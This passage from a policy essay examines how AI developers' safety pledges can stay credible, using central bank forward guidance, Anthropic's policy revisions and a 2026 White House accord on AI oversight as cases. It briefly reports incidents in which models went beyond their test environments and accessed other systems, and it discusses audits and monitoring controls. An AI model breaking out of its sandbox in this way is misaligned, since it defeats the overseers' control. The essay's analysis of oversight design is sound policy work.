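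The model leaves out the pledge's effect on other people. If a rival's restraint depends on believing the pledge, the loss from freedom is greater than b². Nobody can measure b or σ for a real company, though the earlier cases suggest that both are large in AI.

### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

Central banks also make promises that depend on forecasts, and the results are easier to check. In August 2013 the Bank of England wanted households and businesses to know that borrowing would stay cheap. It announced that it would not raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen from 7.8% to 7%, which it expected to take about three years.

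The promise could end early if inflation was forecast to be 2.5% or more in 18 to 24 months' time, if the public lost confidence that inflation would stay under control, or if a separate committee of the Bank judged that there was a threat to financial stability.

Unemployment fell below 7% in the three months to February 2014, and the figures came out in April, eight months after the announcement. The economy had grown faster than the Bank expected and output per worker had barely risen, so companies had to hire more people to meet demand. Wages remained weak, which meant 7% unemployment was a poorer sign of coming inflation than the Bank had assumed.

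The Bank of England had promised not to raise its interest rate while unemployment was above 7%, but it had not promised to raise it afterwards. When 7% unemployment turned out to be a bad signal for raising the rate, the Bank could therefore keep it at 0.5% without breaking its word. It cut the rate in August 2016 and did not raise it until November 2017. A rule that required an increase at 7% would have forced the Bank to raise the rate more than three years earlier.

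But the wording did not keep the promise useful. The Bank had meant to tell borrowers roughly how long rates would stay low, and they could no longer judge that from the 7% unemployment threshold. In February 2014, with unemployment close to the threshold, the Bank switched to guidance based on spare capacity in the economy and other indicators, which outsiders found harder to check. That June the MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend".

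A promise to keep the rate low until the middle of 2016 would have worked well, because the Bank was right that rates would stay low for years. It was wrong about unemployment, the proxy it had chosen. A measurable trigger is better than a date only if the measure remains a good proxy, as the drafters of compute thresholds also discovered. But the Bank could not have known in 2013 that a date would work better, and a fixed date would have been harmful if inflation had risen sharply.

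The US Federal Reserve had first tried giving dates. In August 2011 it said that interest rates would probably stay very low at least until mid-2013. It moved the date to late 2014 in January 2012, and to mid-2015 in September 2012. Each time it moved the date, the public had to guess whether the Fed had become gloomier about the economy or more willing to support it.

In December 2012 the Fed replaced the date with conditions. It expected to keep rates near zero while unemployment was above 6.5%, provided that it forecast inflation of no more than 2.5% and the public did not expect prices to rise rapidly. People could adjust their expectations as new figures came out. But unemployment again fell sooner than expected. The Fed dropped the 6.5% figure in March 2014, when unemployment was 6.7%, and first raised rates in December 2015. Both central banks had good data and large staffs, but neither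 kept its number for more than fifteen months.

### State the premise and what would refute it

A pledge should name the forecasts it depends on and the evidence that would show they were wrong. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic expressed hopes about rivals and governments but set no test for them, so in 2026 it could decide for itself that those hopes had failed. It might instead have written: "If fewer than two of our three closest competitors have promised an equivalent pause by January 2026, we will publish a review of this commitment within 60 days." Readers would then have known that the pause depended partly on others. Sidgwick thought that people generally accept such a condition when the promiser states it openly.

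Stating a pledge's premises also gives the company a way out. It could list so many premises that one is bound to fail, and a rival could undermine the pledge by refusing to cooperate. To reduce these risks, the premises should be few and largely outside the company's control, and the failure of one should lead to a review rather than end the pledge automatically.

### Tie the pledge to measured capability

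In the model, a good trigger must track the danger and be hard to manipulate. Training compute is fairly hard to falsify, but DeepSeek-V3 showed that compute can be a poor measure of ability. Tests of what an AI system can do measure the danger more directly, and they could also have applied to the products built on GPT-4 that the pause letter didn't cover.

Anthropic's experience is the strongest argument against relying on such tests. Its biology tests were inconclusive, and Karnofsky felt heavy pressure to reach the convenient answer. So the pledge should specify what happens when results are unclear. Anthropic's October 2024 rule, under which serious doubt led to more safeguards, is a good model, though a heavy burden for a company that follows it alone.

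### Set an expiry date and a procedure for renewal

When a pledge has no end date, its maker can leave it in place long after the reason for it has gone. An expiry date means someone has to argue for keeping the pledge. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2. It promised to discuss its decision again after six months, and used that review to explain what it had learned.

The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for shows the weakness of ending a pledge on a fixed date. When the six months ended, there were no shared safety protocols, and nobody had agreed on how to decide whether a longer pause was needed. A rival or an impatient manager can also wait for a pledge to expire. These weaknesses matter most when the next step is irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights.

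The drafter therefore has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the pledge. If the pledge places a costly restriction on a fairly harmless product, it can lapse. If it restricts a model that might do great harm, the restriction should continue until the review is finished, and the pledge should set a deadline for that. Without that deadline, a temporary pledge could become permanent merely because its maker never scheduled the review.

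### Name who must update the number, and by when

The AI Act required the European Commission to keep its compute threshold up to date but set no deadline, and the threshold had not changed by July 2026. California's SB 53 requires a yearly review, but only the legislature can act on it, so even a good, timely recommendation could go unused.

A deadline cannot give an agency enough staff or settle a political dispute. It also lets companies and governments know when to lobby, and officials who are short of time may confirm the old figure without much thought. A default would give the deadline more force. For example, the law could change the threshold to a figure set by a published formula unless the agency announces a different one, with reasons, by 1 July.

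Lawmakers would first have to decide whether the threshold should cover every model above a certain ability or only the leading models, because no formula can do both.

### Make the escape clause public and exclusive

Anthropic's 2024 escape clause set sensible conditions, but they had little effect because the company could amend the whole policy without meeting them.

A better version would apply the same conditions to any weakening of the pledge. The company would publish its reasons, name the clause it was using and give perhaps 90 days' notice. The Bank of England's example suggests also letting a different body judge at least one of the conditions.

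Publicity has drawbacks. To justify lowering its safeguards, a company might have to reveal what it knows about a rival's unreleased model or about a weakness in its own. In a real emergency, it may not have 90 days. The clause could let the company act at once in a narrowly defined emergency if it explains itself within a week, giving the sensitive details only to an outside reviewer. Keeping the embarrassment from wearing off is harder, because the first company to use such a clause will attract a lot of attention but the fifth may attract very little.

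### Separate what one will do alone from what one asks of all

Much of the dispute over Anthropic's pause was about whether the company had promised to stop even if other developers continued. Version 3 of its policy separates the company's own duties from its advice to the industry. Amodei's later proposal also separated them, with a long wait for all developers and a 14-day wait at Anthropic.

A pledge can separate what a company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. This makes clear what the company has promised, but the company may promise very little, because it can recommend every expensive measure to the industry and keep only the cheap ones for itself. Williams and Freund identified several things Anthropic could have promised without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

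A conditional promise would partly solve this problem. A company could commit to a 60-day wait that takes effect once, say, three named competitors have signed the same text. Many treaties likewise come into force only after a certain number of states have ratified them. No party is bound alone, though all may still wait for someone else to sign first.

### Prefer measures that are useful under many forecasts

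After GPT-2, Clark advised choosing measures that would help in any future, such as monitoring what AI systems can do. The repairs made during Project Glasswing are another example. Fixing a flaw in an operating system is worthwhile whether rivals catch up with Mythos Preview in six months or three years, and whether or not attackers use AI.

Monitoring is often easy to agree on because it doesn't restrict anyone, but it can show that a danger has arrived without reducing it. If models keep improving faster than forecasters have tended to expect, even a good report on a dangerous model might reach a government after the developer has published the weights. Monitoring is therefore most valuable when a pledge also specifies what its maker will do in response to certain findings.

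### Whether a flexible pledge binds anyone

A sceptic could object that these reviews, conditions and exits leave a company free to do what it likes. Mowshowitz's suggestion that Anthropic write "intending" instead of "committed" reflects this worry.

The objection applies to a general right to reconsider, which brings back the temptation because the company can change the required action when it wishes. In the model, a trigger reduces the damage from bad forecasts because the required action changes with the facts. A pledge can allow a lot of this flexibility and still bind the company if someone else can check the facts.

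Outside review helps with that check. In the numerical example, a reviewer who reduced the manipulation from two weeks to half a week would reduce the loss from 5.8 to about 2. But companies usually choose and pay their reviewers. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) described a credible review as one in which the assessor discloses its business ties, uses defined criteria, has enough access to evidence and is free to report bad news. She also wanted reports to state what the assessor had left out, so that customers do not mistake a narrow test for approval of the whole system. These requirements are sensible, although Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

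Law can deal with the problem of acting alone because it applies to competitors too. It can also make a voluntary pledge more reliable without dictating its content. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false statements about their compliance. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is little to a company worth hundreds of billions. The revocation of Biden's order also showed that a new government can remove a rule before a company has time to build its plans around it.

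### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

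Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company undertakes to set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
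2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law "over time", but committed to the measures "regardless of whether this is required".

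The accord had no dates. After the signing, Trump created a task force to oversee AI policy, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported. On 3 December it met the companies and agreed on a timetable, set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

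| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team; engage an outside auditor; publish a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls; try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance |

The accord's greatest strength is that it depends little on predicting when a particular danger will arrive. Monitoring and audits are useful whether models improve quickly or slowly. The clause on hacking responds to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed, in which models went beyond their test environments. The accord is also clear about who has to act, because each company promises to do these things itself, whatever the others do.

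Wider cooperation was unlikely. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down joint safety work with China around the time he announced the accord. Internal controls can still prevent accidents at American companies, but they could not sustain a promise to slow down if the signatories believed that Chinese developers would overtake them.

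The accord avoids difficult forecasts partly by omitting promises that would be hard to keep. It names no level of capability at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. A company has to remedy the problems it finds, but it can decide how, and whether to keep using the model in the meantime. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic went further than the accord required when it delayed its next model in November because its classifiers were not good enough.

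The accord still rests on unstated forecasts that enough competent auditors exist, that they will find serious faults, and that boards will act on bad news even when doing so is expensive. The first is doubtful. Karnofsky thought in early 2026 that few suitable reviewers existed, and the December timetable gave the companies four weeks to hire one.

The companies can probably meet that deadline because it demands so little. The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, and Desai warned that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might even hire the firm that helped design its controls. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Stan pointed out that the accord also sets no date by which the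 auditors must finish.

The January deadlines have similar gaps. The minimum standards are internal, so a company can make its audit easier to pass by setting them low. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January, so a company that misses that date has not clearly broken its word. By February, outsiders should be able to tell whether the companies have hired auditors and formed teams, but perhaps not whether any model is safer.

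The timetable does show that a named body can improve a vague pledge. It took the task force and the companies just over nine weeks to turn four undated commitments into five dated ones. They could use the next meeting to add the missing parts, for example:

- **Audit:** Each auditor publishes its first findings by 30 June 2027, along with its business ties to the company and any tests the company refused to allow.
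- **Trigger:** If a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, the company suspends the model's use in similar work until the auditor confirms that the fault is fixed.
- **Exit:** A company that wants to weaken or leave the accord gives 90 days' public notice and explains why.
- **Renewal:** The task force reviews the standards every six months. The existing standards stay in force until it publishes new ones.
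- **Law:** If any signatory misses a deadline by more than 60 days, the others ask Congress to make the measures compulsory.

The suspension rule would be the hardest to agree on, because it could interrupt a company's most valuable work at short notice. It would also give companies a reason not to look too closely for unauthorised access, so the auditor would need to see the monitoring records directly. The rule on publishing audits would be a much smaller burden, and without it the public will have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what their auditors found.
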